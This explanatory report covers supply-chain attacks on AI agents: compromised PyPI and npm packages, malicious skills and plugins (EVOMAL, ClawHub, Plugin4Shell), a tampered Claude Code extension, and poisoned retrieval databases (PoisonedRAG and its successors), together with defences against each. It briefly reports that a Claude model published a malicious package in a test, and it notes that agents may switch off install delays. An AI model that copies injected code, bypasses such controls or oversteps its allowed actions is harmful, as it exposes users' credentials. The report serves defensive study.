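TechRadar estimates around 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on the package's usual 6,900 downloads a day, or about 287 an hour. That estimate fits only the first 31 minutes. Over all 39 minutes, the same rate gives about 187 downloads, and Read's figure of 41,000 downloads a week gives about 159.

Both estimates assume that downloads arrive evenly through the day and that every download fetches the newest version. The first assumption may make the estimates too low, because the attack took place during the American working day. The second certainly makes them too high. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for connecting software to language models, and PyPI reported more than 119,000 downloads in two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI calculated that this was 40–50% of the normal number of installations, and that the rest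 had requested a specific older version. If the same share applied to agent-framework, there were roughly 65 to 95 malicious downloads.

That is still not a count of victims. Some of the downloads probably came from security companies' scanners, and one build server may download a package many times. But one infected build server can hold the credentials for dozens of projects. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* points out that the public statistics cover the whole project, so they can't show how many victims there were.

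### Two-factor login and trusted publishing

Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing, so a maintainer needs a password and a second proof, often a code from a phone. This stops someone who has only the password, but a fake login page can also collect the code and immediately pass it to the real site. PyPI suffered such a phishing attack in July 2025. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook explains that a hardware key prevents this because the browser ties the key's response to the site's web address, and the fake site has a different address.

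Two-factor login also doesn't apply to tokens, so whoever held the durabletask token didn't need a code to publish. Trusted publishing removes the stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of the job's identity, which the registry exchanges for a short-lived token.

This would probably have stopped the durabletask attack. Upwind found that Microsoft had published the last clean version with a stored PyPI token, and the attacker used a stolen one. Whether it would have helped agent-framework depends on how that compromise happened, which remains unexplained. If the attacker did control an administrator's GitHub account, they could perhaps have started the publishing workflow, and the registry would have accepted the result. PyPI advises projects to require a person's approval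 before the publishing job runs, which helps unless the attacker also controls the approver's account.

The registry also has to identify the right repository. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Bloom Security found in npm's version of trusted publishing. npm identified a repository by its name and ignored its permanent ID number. GitHub names can pass to new owners, so a stranger who took over an abandoned name could presumably have published as the original project without stealing anything. More than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million downloads in total, were vulnerable. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

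This resembles the mistake in the author filters that recognised trusted bots by name. For a while, it made "published by this repository" a weaker claim than maintainers thought.

### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where a package file came from, usually naming the repository and the workflow that built it. Anyone can check the signature to see whether the file has changed since it was signed. According to PyPI, its attestations let users notice when a release has not come through a project's usual workflow.

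The three durabletask releases would have looked suspicious on those grounds, since StepSecurity found that none had a matching release or build job in Microsoft's repository. However, a missing attestation is only a warning if earlier versions had one, and a project that publishes with a stored token may never have produced any. Someone also has to check for attestations, because installers that accept packages with or without them don't protect the user.

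A valid attestation shows that a particular workflow built the file, but not that the workflow was free of tampering or that the source code was safe. The malicious TanStack releases carried a legitimate identity because the attackers had got inside the real publishing job. An attestation for XZ Utils would have correctly named Jia Tan's project. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises developers to stop treating attestation badges as a sign that a package is safe to install. That seems right, though attestations still help investigators work out which builds to distrust after a compromise.

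### Pinned versions

Developers can avoid surprise updates by pinning, which means naming the exact version of each package they want. A lock file pins every package in a project and records each file's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The installer rejects any file whose checksum doesn't match.

A lock file that named version 1.26.0 would have protected a project from the agent-framework compromise, because the project would have kept installing that version. IT-Administrator claims that lock files would not have helped, since the malicious versions came from the real publisher, but this is true only for projects that updated their lock files during those 39 minutes. Those files would have recorded the malicious version's checksum, and the projects would have kept reinstalling it until PyPI removed it, because a matching checksum shows only that the code has not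 changed.

A version number without a checksum gives weaker protection because a publisher could later add another file to the same release. In July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement by PyPI developer Seth Larson, quoted by Willison. Larson knew of no attack that had added files this way.

Many packages can't pin their dependencies to exact versions because they have to work alongside packages that need different ones, so they accept a range. Blake Crosley reports that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM accepted its malicious versions. A developer who had never heard of LiteLLM could therefore have installed one through another package, unless their own lock file also covered indirect dependencies.

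### Waiting seven days

Users have to update eventually, and an install delay makes updating safer by refusing recently published versions. Under a seven-day rule, an installer on 17 November would have skipped both malicious versions of agent-framework and installed the newest version published by 10 November. PyPI would have removed the malicious versions more than six days before the rule allowed them.

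Seven days is far longer than this attack required. The table gives the time each malicious release stayed available.

| Package | Time before removal |
|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |

telnyx is a package that attackers compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM. A one-day delay would have covered every release in the table, and also the bad version of Cline, which lasted about eight hours. But all of these are attacks that somebody noticed quickly. The XZ backdoor survived for 34 days, so a user with a seven-day rule would have installed it.

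A strict seven-day wait before installing new versions leaves users exposed when a new version fixes a dangerous flaw. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a bug in a web library, and its developers publish a fix on Monday morning. A company that follows the rule keeps a vulnerable website until the following Monday. Publishing the fix may also increase the danger during that week, because anyone can compare the two versions to find the flaw. The rule would have spared agent-framework's users 39 minutes of risk, but it would add a week of risk to every urgent fix.

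So the rule needs an exception, and PyPI recommends pairing delays with a vulnerability scanner that lets security updates through. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the delay for security fixes by default. The exception should depend on a security advisory that someone other than the publisher has checked, because an attacker who can publish a release can also describe it as an urgent security fix. But a fix with no advisory, perhaps because its developers didn't realise how serious the bug was, still has to wait.

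With that exception in place, a delay does very little harm to most projects, and one to three days (PyPI's own example uses three) looks better than seven. The extra days would help only against attacks that take longer to find, and none of the releases in the table did.

An agent can bypass the delay, because pip, Python's standard installer, has an option that turns it off for a single command. If the version an agent needs is missing, the agent may well look up the option and use it, even with no attacker involved. Companies can prevent this by having agents install from an internal copy of the registry that holds only approved versions. The delay can then run on a server that the agent has no permission to change. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended such a copy in comments to Help Net Security after the November attack.

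### Who finds an attack if everyone waits

The obvious objection to install delays is that they rely on less careful companies to install the malicious version first and notice something odd. If everyone waited seven days, the attack would begin on the eighth day.

Defenders of delays reply that scanners find most attacks, and the delays don't apply to scanners. Security companies download new releases as they appear, search the code for suspicious changes and sometimes run it in isolation. The agent-framework case supports this argument, since three such companies caught the malicious versions. Upwind's scanner raised an alert about durabletask roughly 11 minutes after the first upload. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a malicious package that a Claude model published on PyPI during a misconfigured security test. Within an hour it had run on 15 real systems, including a security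 company's malware scanner.

The LiteLLM attack is less reassuring because ordinary users seem to have mattered a good deal in detecting it, and it had by far the most downloads. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Snyk lists a public warning from an outside company, FutureSearch, ten minutes earlier. A user, not a scanner, also found the XZ backdoor.

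Nobody knows what share of attacks scanners find, because the statistics omit attacks that everyone missed. That share could also fall. Upwind reports that attackers increasingly adapt their malware to evade analysis tools, and universal delays would give them a new reason to make it lie dormant for a week. Universal delays would still help. If nobody installed a new version for three days, scanners would have that time to check it before it could harm anyone, whereas now they have to finish before the first installations. Delays would be worth adopting universally if scanners caught even half of all attacks.

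A company that adopts a delay benefits from the scanning, so it should also be willing to pay for some of it. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects every day and relies on outside researchers to report most of the malware it handles.

### What quarantine leaves in place

Detection protects users only once the registry acts on it. LiteLLM's exposure continued for 72 minutes after PyPI received the first report, nearly half of the total. During the phishing attack of July 2025, a volunteer PyPI administrator began to investigate one evening but had to leave about half an hour later (PyPI, 2025). Staff took up the investigation on Monday morning.

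PyPI has since automated part of the decision. It now quarantines a package without an administrator once reports against it carry enough weight, and reports from a group of trusted researchers count for more. PyPI stopped telnyx this way, although it still took almost two hours from the first report. Automatic quarantines will sometimes block honest releases, but a maintainer can have a quarantine reversed, whereas the theft of a password can't be undone. PyPI also plans more automation and a way to publish a release for inspection before people can install it, but these are unlikely to arrive before 2027, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

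Quarantine also does not revoke the attacker's access. In November PyPI blocked one version of agent-framework, and two minutes later the attacker uploaded another. Freezing all uploads to the project as soon as the first version was confirmed as malicious would have prevented this. The maintainers could not have published a clean replacement during the freeze, but they would have had little need for one because version 1.26.0 was still available and safe.

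### Shai-Hulud and the Tensorlake release

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, or self-spreading programs, that steal publishing credentials from infected machines and use them to publish infected versions of the packages the victim maintains. Each new victim who maintains packages can spread the worm further. The SANS Internet Storm Center counted 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages in a single wave in May 2026.

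On 8 October 2026, a malicious version of Tensorlake's npm package appeared, and researchers have linked it to this family. Tensorlake runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that this isolation was irrelevant because the malicious code ran when developers installed the package on their own computers and build servers. Researchers detected it after about 11 minutes. At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded about 13 times by then, but a worm can still spread widely if just one of those downloads is by the maintainer of a popular package.

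Two-factor login does not slow such a worm down once it finds a working token. Trusted publishing leaves fewer tokens to find, so an ordinary developer's laptop is much less useful to the worm. But Microsoft (2026) found that, on a build server, the variant behind the May wave could exchange a workflow's short-lived identity for the right to publish. The resulting release carries a legitimate identity, as the TanStack releases did.

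Pinning and delays work better because they don't depend on who published the release. They also protect people who don't use them. Suppose each infected maintainer would infect an average of 1.5 others before the registry intervened, so the worm would grow. If half of all installations ignored new versions for a day, the average would fall to about 0.75 and the worm would die out. The real numbers are unknown, and some maintainers matter far more to the spread than others, but this wider protection is a good reason for registries to make a short delay the default.

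The order of cleanup matters after a Shai-Hulud attack. Mishcon de Reya warns that the Tensorlake malware monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and that revoking one could in some circumstances trigger code to erase the user's files. Victims therefore have to remove the malware before revoking the tokens, which gives the attacker a little longer to use them.

### How agents choose packages

Agents increase the number of package installations that nobody reviews. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's, excluding dependencies. These figures are rough, because Bloom sells protection against this risk and Adebayo's article does not explain how Bloom counted the installations.

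An agent often gets a package's name from the language model's memory, and the model may make one up. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. About 5% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. Installing an invented package fails unless someone has registered the name. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore ask the same models similar questions, note which names recur, and register them.

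Those models are several generations old, and the rates are weak evidence about current agents, which can search a registry before they install anything. But searching helps only until an attacker registers the name. After that, the agent finds a real package with a plausible description.

A package's description can be part of the attack. In the PromptMink campaign, attackers documented their packages in a way meant to attract agents. The model compares several existing packages and picks the one that seems to fit best, judging the attacker's package by text the attacker wrote. This attack does not require the model to invent a package.

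Most registry controls don't help in either case, because the attacker is the package's legitimate owner. They can log in with a hardware key, use trusted publishing and provide a valid attestation. A lock file will pin the wrong package the agent chose. An install delay gives scanners time to examine a newly registered package, but an attacker can publish a harmless package, wait a month while it gains age and perhaps some downloads, and then add malicious code. One reason to apply the delay to every version, and not only to new packages, is that scanners then have time to examine the malicious update too.

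The internal registry does address this, because installation fails for any package the company has never approved, whether the model invented the name or believed a misleading description. Someone then has to decide whether the package is genuine and needed. This is probably manageable even at 350 installations a month, since most are presumably of packages the company already uses and a person has to review only the first request for each new one. A small company without anyone to do this could let agents install freely from a list of well-known packages and have them ask the developer about everything else.

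## Malicious code in the skills and plugins that agents share

A company that approves every package its agents install may still let them load skills from elsewhere. A skill contains instructions for a task, such as filling in a tax form or running a project's tests, and often includes code. A plugin bundles skills with other add-ons. The software company Red Hat (2026) points out that the text of a skill file becomes part of the model's instructions, so a bad skill can carry a prompt injection as well as malicious code. A plugin can also connect the agent to an outside server, and whoever runs that server can change what it returns without modifying the plugin.

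### How agents write skills from other skills

Some agents write skills as well as loading them. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. It searches a shared library for skills whose descriptions resemble the task, reads the closest matches and writes a small tool modelled on them. It then saves the tool in the library for other agents to use. If one of the skills it read contained malicious code, the agent may have copied that code into the new tool.

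*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers built a library of 232 harmless programming skills and added eight malicious ones. Each malicious skill did something useful but also contained code that sent credentials to an attacker. They surrounded this code with comments and function calls that made it look like a required part of every tool. All the credentials were fake, and the "attacker" was a server on the same machine.

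Wu and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from GitHub, using the 153 whose wording suggested a need for programming tools. For each report, the agent saw the source code of the five skills with the closest descriptions and had to write a new reusable tool. The table shows how often six models copied the disguised malicious code, and how often they copied from the same skills without the disguise or the malicious code. It also shows what happened over five rounds of reuse after the planted skills were removed.

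| Model | Copied malicious code | Copied from harmless versions | Five rounds after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% | Fell almost to zero |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 11.8% | Roughly steady |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% | Rose to 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5% | 2.0% | Rose to 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% | Fell by about half |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% | Fell almost to zero |

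The search returned at least one planted skill among its five results on 78.4% of tasks. This rate was the same for every model because the search doesn't use the model. When the search returned a planted skill, GPT-OSS copied the malicious code about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek more than half the time. Nearly all the copies ran and contacted the server.

The disguise accounts for most of the copying. Without it, DeepSeek reproduced the malicious code on only 11.1% of tasks, close to the rate at which it copied from the harmless versions. What the helper code does therefore seems to have little effect on whether the model copies it.

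These rates probably overstate the risk of copying in ordinary use, because the agent had to write a tool for every task and could not run an existing one. But an agent that can run existing skills might run the planted one directly, which would be no better for its owner. Over all 500 bug reports, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. The attack doesn't need eight planted skills, since DeepSeek still copied the code on 19.6% of tasks when there was only one.

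Wu and colleagues also report that Qwen3 reached a rate of 86.7% when the planted skills' descriptions matched one family of tasks. That family had only 15 tasks, and on 46.7% of them Qwen3 copied from the harmless versions of the skills. Across three such families, with 85 tasks in total, the models' rates ranged from 35% to 64%.

### One bad skill through three rounds

Suppose a company's agents share a library, and someone adds a public test-running skill that secretly steals credentials. In the first round, the agent working on the date bug reads this skill, copies the hidden code into its own tool and runs it, which gives the attacker that agent's credentials. The agent saves the tool under a new name, "check date formats".

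The company then learns that the public skill is malicious and deletes it. In the second round, an agent repairing a calendar finds "check date formats" and writes another tool from it, including the hidden code. In the third round, another agent copies the calendar tool. A search for the original skill's name or publisher would find neither copy.

After each round of the experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced half of the library with newly written skills. The malicious code's survival depended on both how often agents found the copies and how readily they copied them. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose tools that kept turning up in searches for unrelated tasks. DeepSeek's tools were more specialised, and its agent never retrieved an infected one in 765 later attempts.

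Wu and colleagues describe this with a formula from the study of epidemics. The average number of infected skills that each infected skill produces in the next round is

ρ = c × q × φ,

where c is the chance that an agent copies the malicious code when it sees it, q is the number of times agents retrieve the skill in a round, and φ is the share of newly written skills that enter the library. The infection should grow if ρ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For DeepSeek, the formula gave about 5.5, yet the infection collapsed. The researchers had measured q for each infected skill on its own, whereas in the full library the skills competed for the same five places. So the formula helps to explain why a model that copies a lot can still be a poor carrier, but it can't tell a company which model is safe.

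### Where a control would stop the copies

A review gate on the public skill would prevent all three rounds if the reviewer recognised the hidden code. Automated reviewers did badly at this. A standard code scanner flagged all eight planted skills, but only two of them after the researchers changed one line in each. A prompt injection classifier also flagged all eight, along with 47% of the harmless skills in the library. A list of forbidden names caught none of the planted skills.

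The company could also review each new tool before the agent saves it. This would protect the second and third agents, but the first agent would already have run its tool. Wu and colleagues tried a filter that kept every infected tool out of the library, but the malicious code still ran on 49 of the 153 tasks. To prevent the first theft, the company has to review the tool before it runs, or run it where there are no credentials to steal.

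As with packages, a publisher's signature doesn't protect users when the publisher is the attacker. If the library automatically signed everything the company's agents wrote, "check date formats" would look more trustworthy than the skill it came from. A signature would help if it meant that a reviewer had approved that exact tool.

In the separate library that Wu and colleagues propose, agents can search only skills that a curator has signed, and anything an agent writes goes into a second store that searches exclude. In the example, the hidden code would reach "check date formats" but spread no further. The researchers prove that copies cannot spread through such a library if agents cannot obtain the curator's key or see the excluded skills some other way. They did not test the library, and the proof doesn't cover a curator who signs a bad skill by mistake.

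Requiring a person to review each new tool before others can use it removes much of the reason for letting agents write skills. A company could shorten the wait for popular tools by counting how often each excluded tool would have appeared in a search and reviewing the most frequent ones first. It should also record which skills an agent had read when it wrote a new one, so that after deleting a malicious public skill, it can find the skills that agents wrote after reading it.

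### A warning in the prompt

Wu and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which was to add a short security note to the agent's standing instructions. The note warns that retrieved skills may contain code that falsely claims to be required, and tells the agent to copy only what the task needs. On the main attack, it cut the copying rate for every model to 1.8% or less, and none of the copied code ran. The worst result in any test was one infected tool in a family of 15 tasks.

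The note did not cause a statistically significant fall in task completion for any model, but a task counted as complete if the agent submitted a solution within 15 steps, whether or not it was correct. With 153 tasks in each condition, the study could also have missed a fall of several percentage points, perhaps as many as ten. Skill libraries exist partly so that agents can copy good code, but with the note, DeepSeek copied from the harmless skills in only 2.0% of tasks, down from 13.7%.

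The note's instruction to refuse such code matters a lot. Versions that only urged the agent to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at 30% or 31%, while paraphrases that kept the instruction worked about as well as the original. Wu and colleagues also rewrote the disguise in several ways to get around the note, and the rate stayed at or below 1.3%. They did not test an attacker who had obtained the note's exact text and optimised an attack against it. The note is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it still relies on the model to follow it.

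### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. At the beginning of 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. In February, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined (about 12%) were malicious. Most of the malicious skills told the user to install an extra program first, which stole passwords, so the skill's own files could look harmless.

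OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill on ClawHub. The marketplace blocks skills that the service flags as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and repeats the scans daily. Its developers cautioned that a carefully hidden prompt injection could still get through.

ClawHub's 12% rate is unusually high for a skill marketplace. A larger audit cited by Wu and colleagues found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. The two audits covered different collections and may have used different standards of proof, so the difference in rates doesn't measure the effect of scanning. Even the lower rate is a problem for agents that choose skills by their descriptions, as they do with packages.

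### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

A clean scan stops being useful if the publisher can change the skill afterwards. Plugin marketplaces therefore pin each plugin to a commit, a snapshot of the code identified by a string calculated from its contents. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that the major coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it.

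The flaw in the first three came from confusing two names. Git, the software that stores the code and its history, can let a repository's owner give a branch the same name as the pinned snapshot. If the owner did this, the agent could load the branch and still report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix takes one line, which checks the downloaded code against the pin and stops if they differ. Python's lock files already work this way, since the installer calculates a file's checksum after downloading it.

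An attacker had to gain control of a plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and changing it later or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR says it has found 925 skills in active use whose repositories had been taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the swapped code could arrive without the victim doing anything when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version.

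AIR's claim that millions of agents were vulnerable needs qualification. GitHub rejects branch names that look like snapshot identifiers, so for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot the attack worked only with plugins hosted elsewhere, for example on Bitbucket or a company's own server. AIR also sells a rival marketplace. It described the flaw as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which seems inconsistent with the Cline compromise seven months earlier. The flaw was real, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it.

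Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own site blocks the misleading names, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and will not fix it. A marketplace can't repair the check because the comparison has to happen on the user's machine. People who keep using Gemini CLI therefore cannot rely on its pin.

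### The false Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's marketplace distributed a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension as if it were an ordinary update. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that it was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attack began with an access key exposed by Fireworks AI, which runs language models for Cursor. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, some of which contained credentials, and used those credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems. The attacker then used a stolen internal credential to put the modified extension in the marketplace's cache.

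The extension's malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded it. It tried to give the attacker remote login access and sent back details of the machine. These included the names of stored secrets but not their values, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor says the remote login would have failed on most machines because a key step required administrator rights. Removing the extension was not enough because the code had installed other files that ran without it.

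Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, first reported that it came from Open VSX, a store that several editors share, but corrected this a day later, according to Menow's *Claude Code*. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy on its marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its own systems had not been breached.

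The attacker changed the copy of Anthropic's extension that the marketplace distributed, so neither Anthropic's reputation nor any earlier review of the real extension protected Cursor's users. A scan at publication would probably have missed the change, since the attacker seems to have altered the cache directly. A signature made with a key that only Anthropic held would have exposed the change if the editor had checked it on the user's machine. Waiting a day before updating would also have protected users, as it would have with agent-framework.

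### What scanning, pinning and review establish

A clean scan shows only that the scanner detected nothing malicious in the files it checked. Scanning can cover a whole marketplace every day, so it is a good way to remove crude attacks. It works much less well against instructions in ordinary language, because whether an instruction is suspicious can depend on what the skill is for. A skill for publishing a website may have a good reason to tell the agent to read a password, but the same instruction would be alarming in a skill for formatting tables.

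A pin, like a lock file, shows only that the files haven't changed, and Plugin4Shell removed even that assurance. If a plugin fetches its instructions from an outside server, the pin covers the server's address but not the instructions it sends.

Only review checks whether a skill should do what it does. A reviewer might question why a date checker needs credentials, even if its code resembles no known malware. But approval covers only the version the reviewer read, so an approved skill also needs a working version pin. A company could keep reviewed skills in an internal registry, as it can with packages, and review any outside server as a separate supplier. Skills written by the company's own agents should go through the same review as outside skills, because an agent may have copied parts of them from an outside source.

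## Poisoned documents in retrieval databases

An attacker can mislead an agent with a document that contains no code and no instructions. Suppose an employee asks a company's helpdesk agent where to reset a password, and the agent searches the company's files. If an attacker has added a page with the wrong web address, the agent may pass that address on, and the employee will type the old password into the attacker's site.

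### How an agent looks things up

Many such agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works in four steps:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too.
3. The search compares the question's vector with those of the passages and fetches the k closest, where k is often five or ten.
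4. A language model receives the question and these passages, and answers from them.

The third step measures only how closely a passage resembles the question. It does not check who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

### PoisonedRAG

Most later work builds on an experiment by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They worked out that a poisoned text succeeds only if the search fetches it and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Each of their texts therefore had one part that resembled the question and another that stated the false answer as fact.

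A poisoned text needs both to appear in the search results and to steer the model towards the attacker's answer. On one set of questions, texts that merely repeated the question filled the search results but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised to make the model give that answer never appeared in the results and succeeded 2% of the time.

Zou and colleagues tested this attack on three databases, with about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. They chose 100 questions for each database and inserted five poisoned texts per question, without looking at the database or querying the target model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. A large database gave little protection, because a poisoned text only has to resemble one question more closely than the genuine passages do.

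These success rates are now mostly of historical interest. The models are old, and the system fetched only five passages per question, so the attacker's five texts made up 89% to 100% of what the model read. The success rate fell when the system fetched more passages.

### One poisoned passage among ten

A more realistic attacker can add only one document to the database. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced a single-document attack in which the text presents the correct answer as outdated. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested this attack on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, using a system that retrieved ten passages at a time from a database of about 2.7 million. The test used 921 questions for which a correct passage normally appeared among those ten.

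In plain RAG, the attack changed the answers to 81.9% of the questions the system had previously answered correctly. One poisoned passage in ten was usually enough to change an answer, even when the correct answer was also in the model's context.

The same model resisted the attack much better in a recursive design, where it writes code to search and compare a larger collection of passages on the topic. The attack succeeded only 24.4% of the time, and both designs answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack. Some of this advantage may come from reading more genuine passages. Korn also tried a design in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debate. It gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, though Korn's version differed from the original. These results come from a single-author preprint that tested one model, but the gap of 58 percentage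 points in attack success between the first two designs is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), 7 of 15 attack scenarios succeeded against GPT-5.3 (46.7%), 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60%) and 14 against Llama 4 (93.3%). With so few scenarios, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be equally vulnerable.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91% with one poisoned document per question, on small and mostly older models. The databases were also tiny. One contained 100 poisoned passages and between 115 and 127 genuine ones, so nearly half of it was poisoned. The attack succeeded most often there and least often in the largest database, which had 9,139 genuine passages. The sets of questions also differed, so the smaller share of poisoned passages may not fully explain the lower success rate.

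### False statements and injected instructions

Lu and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because their documents contain only false statements. Zou and colleagues compared false statements with injected instructions. The instructions produced the attacker's intended answer for 62%, 93% and 71% of questions in the three databases, less often than false statements did in all three. The instructions were also less likely to appear in the search results for two of the databases.

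A defence against planted instructions can easily miss planted false information, and the reverse is also true. An injection classifier looks for instructions to the model, so it can miss a false statement such as "passwords can be reset at this address". Taking away the helpdesk agent's tools doesn't help either, because the agent does harm by giving users the false address in its answer. A system that checks facts against several sources can miss an instruction to copy the agent's files into a web link, because the instruction may contain no factual claim to check.

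General warnings are a poor substitute for either defence. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) told Llama-3-8B, an older small model, to be cautious about unreliable evidence. When one of five passages was poisoned, this warning raised the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim from 35% to 61% on one question set and from 42% to 55% on another. They do not establish why. The note that stopped agents from copying malicious skills was much more specific.

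In their study, the attack's measured success rate depended heavily on the scoring. When they included every answer that contained the attacker's claim, the count was 60 out of 100 both with and without a filter called TrustRAG. But some of those answers mentioned the claim to reject it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count was 35 without the filter and 11 with it.

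### Voting across passages

In plain RAG, one poisoned passage can affect how the model reads all the others. RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately. Software then combines the answers, for example by taking a vote on a multiple-choice question.

Suppose the search returns ten passages for the password question, and the attacker controls two of them. Each of the other eight supports the real address, an old address that the attacker has since registered, or a third site. Both poisoned passages count as votes for the old address. The table shows three ways the eight genuine votes might be split.

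| Real address | Old address | Third site | Lead | Result after two poisoned votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Real address wins, 5 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie, 4 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Old address wins, 5 to 4 |

The attacker can add at most one vote per poisoned passage. The result is therefore certain when

v₁ − v₂ > p,

where v₁ and v₂ are the genuine votes for the first and second choices, and p is the number of poisoned passages. This holds whatever the attacker writes, even with full knowledge of the defence. It fails in the second and third rows, and it can never hold when the attacker controls five passages out of ten, because five genuine votes cannot give a lead of more than five. It also protects only whatever most of the genuine passages support. If most of them are out of date, the vote reliably returns the outdated answer.

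Free-form answers need another method, since two correct answers may share few words. One version of RobustRAG collects the keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer again from the keywords alone. Each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, so a poisoned passage has limited influence here too.

Xiang and colleagues' defence could guarantee correct answers to 38% of the questions in one free-form test when one passage in ten was poisoned. Without an attack, the system answered 71% of them correctly, compared with 69% for plain RAG. The guarantee is a minimum, and the system did considerably better against actual attacks. False statements and injected instructions succeeded in at most 15% of cases, compared with up to 100% against plain RAG. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The tests again used old models, but the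 voting argument doesn't depend on the model.

Dahal and Xiong retested the keyword method with one poisoned passage among five. On simple factual questions, it cut the share of answers endorsing the attacker's claim from 42% to 20%. It didn't clearly help on questions that require facts from several passages, which makes sense because a model that reads one passage at a time cannot connect them. When all five passages were poisoned, more than half of the method's answers to both sets of questions endorsed the attacker's claim. A separate detector based on search scores caught 59 of 60 bad answers with one poisoned passage but none with five.

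Voting among answers drawn from separate passages suits web search, where many independent pages answer the same question. A company handbook may have only one page on password resets, so a single poisoned page is enough to tie the vote. Voting also protects only the final answer. If the model has tools while it reads each passage, an injected instruction can trigger a tool call before the vote, so the model should not have tools at that stage.

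### Who can add a document

RobustRAG's guarantee assumes a limit on the number of poisoned passages, but RobustRAG does not enforce it. A company could enforce one by having the search return at most one passage per author. An attacker would then need several accounts to dominate the results. Getting them is difficult if the company issues the accounts, but easy if anyone can register.

Companies can also misjudge who is able to add text to their database. Only a few people may be allowed to edit the handbook, but if the same search covers emails, support tickets and web pages, any customer who opens a ticket can add to the database. Restricting who edits the handbook then offers little protection, because the search ranks the customer's text alongside it.

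Source tiers deal with this by recording how much the company trusts each document. The helpdesk's database might have one tier for pages the IT department has approved, another for pages any employee can edit, and a third for everything from outside the company. For a question about passwords, the software would search only the first tier, so the attacker's page would not reach the model even if it matched the question perfectly.

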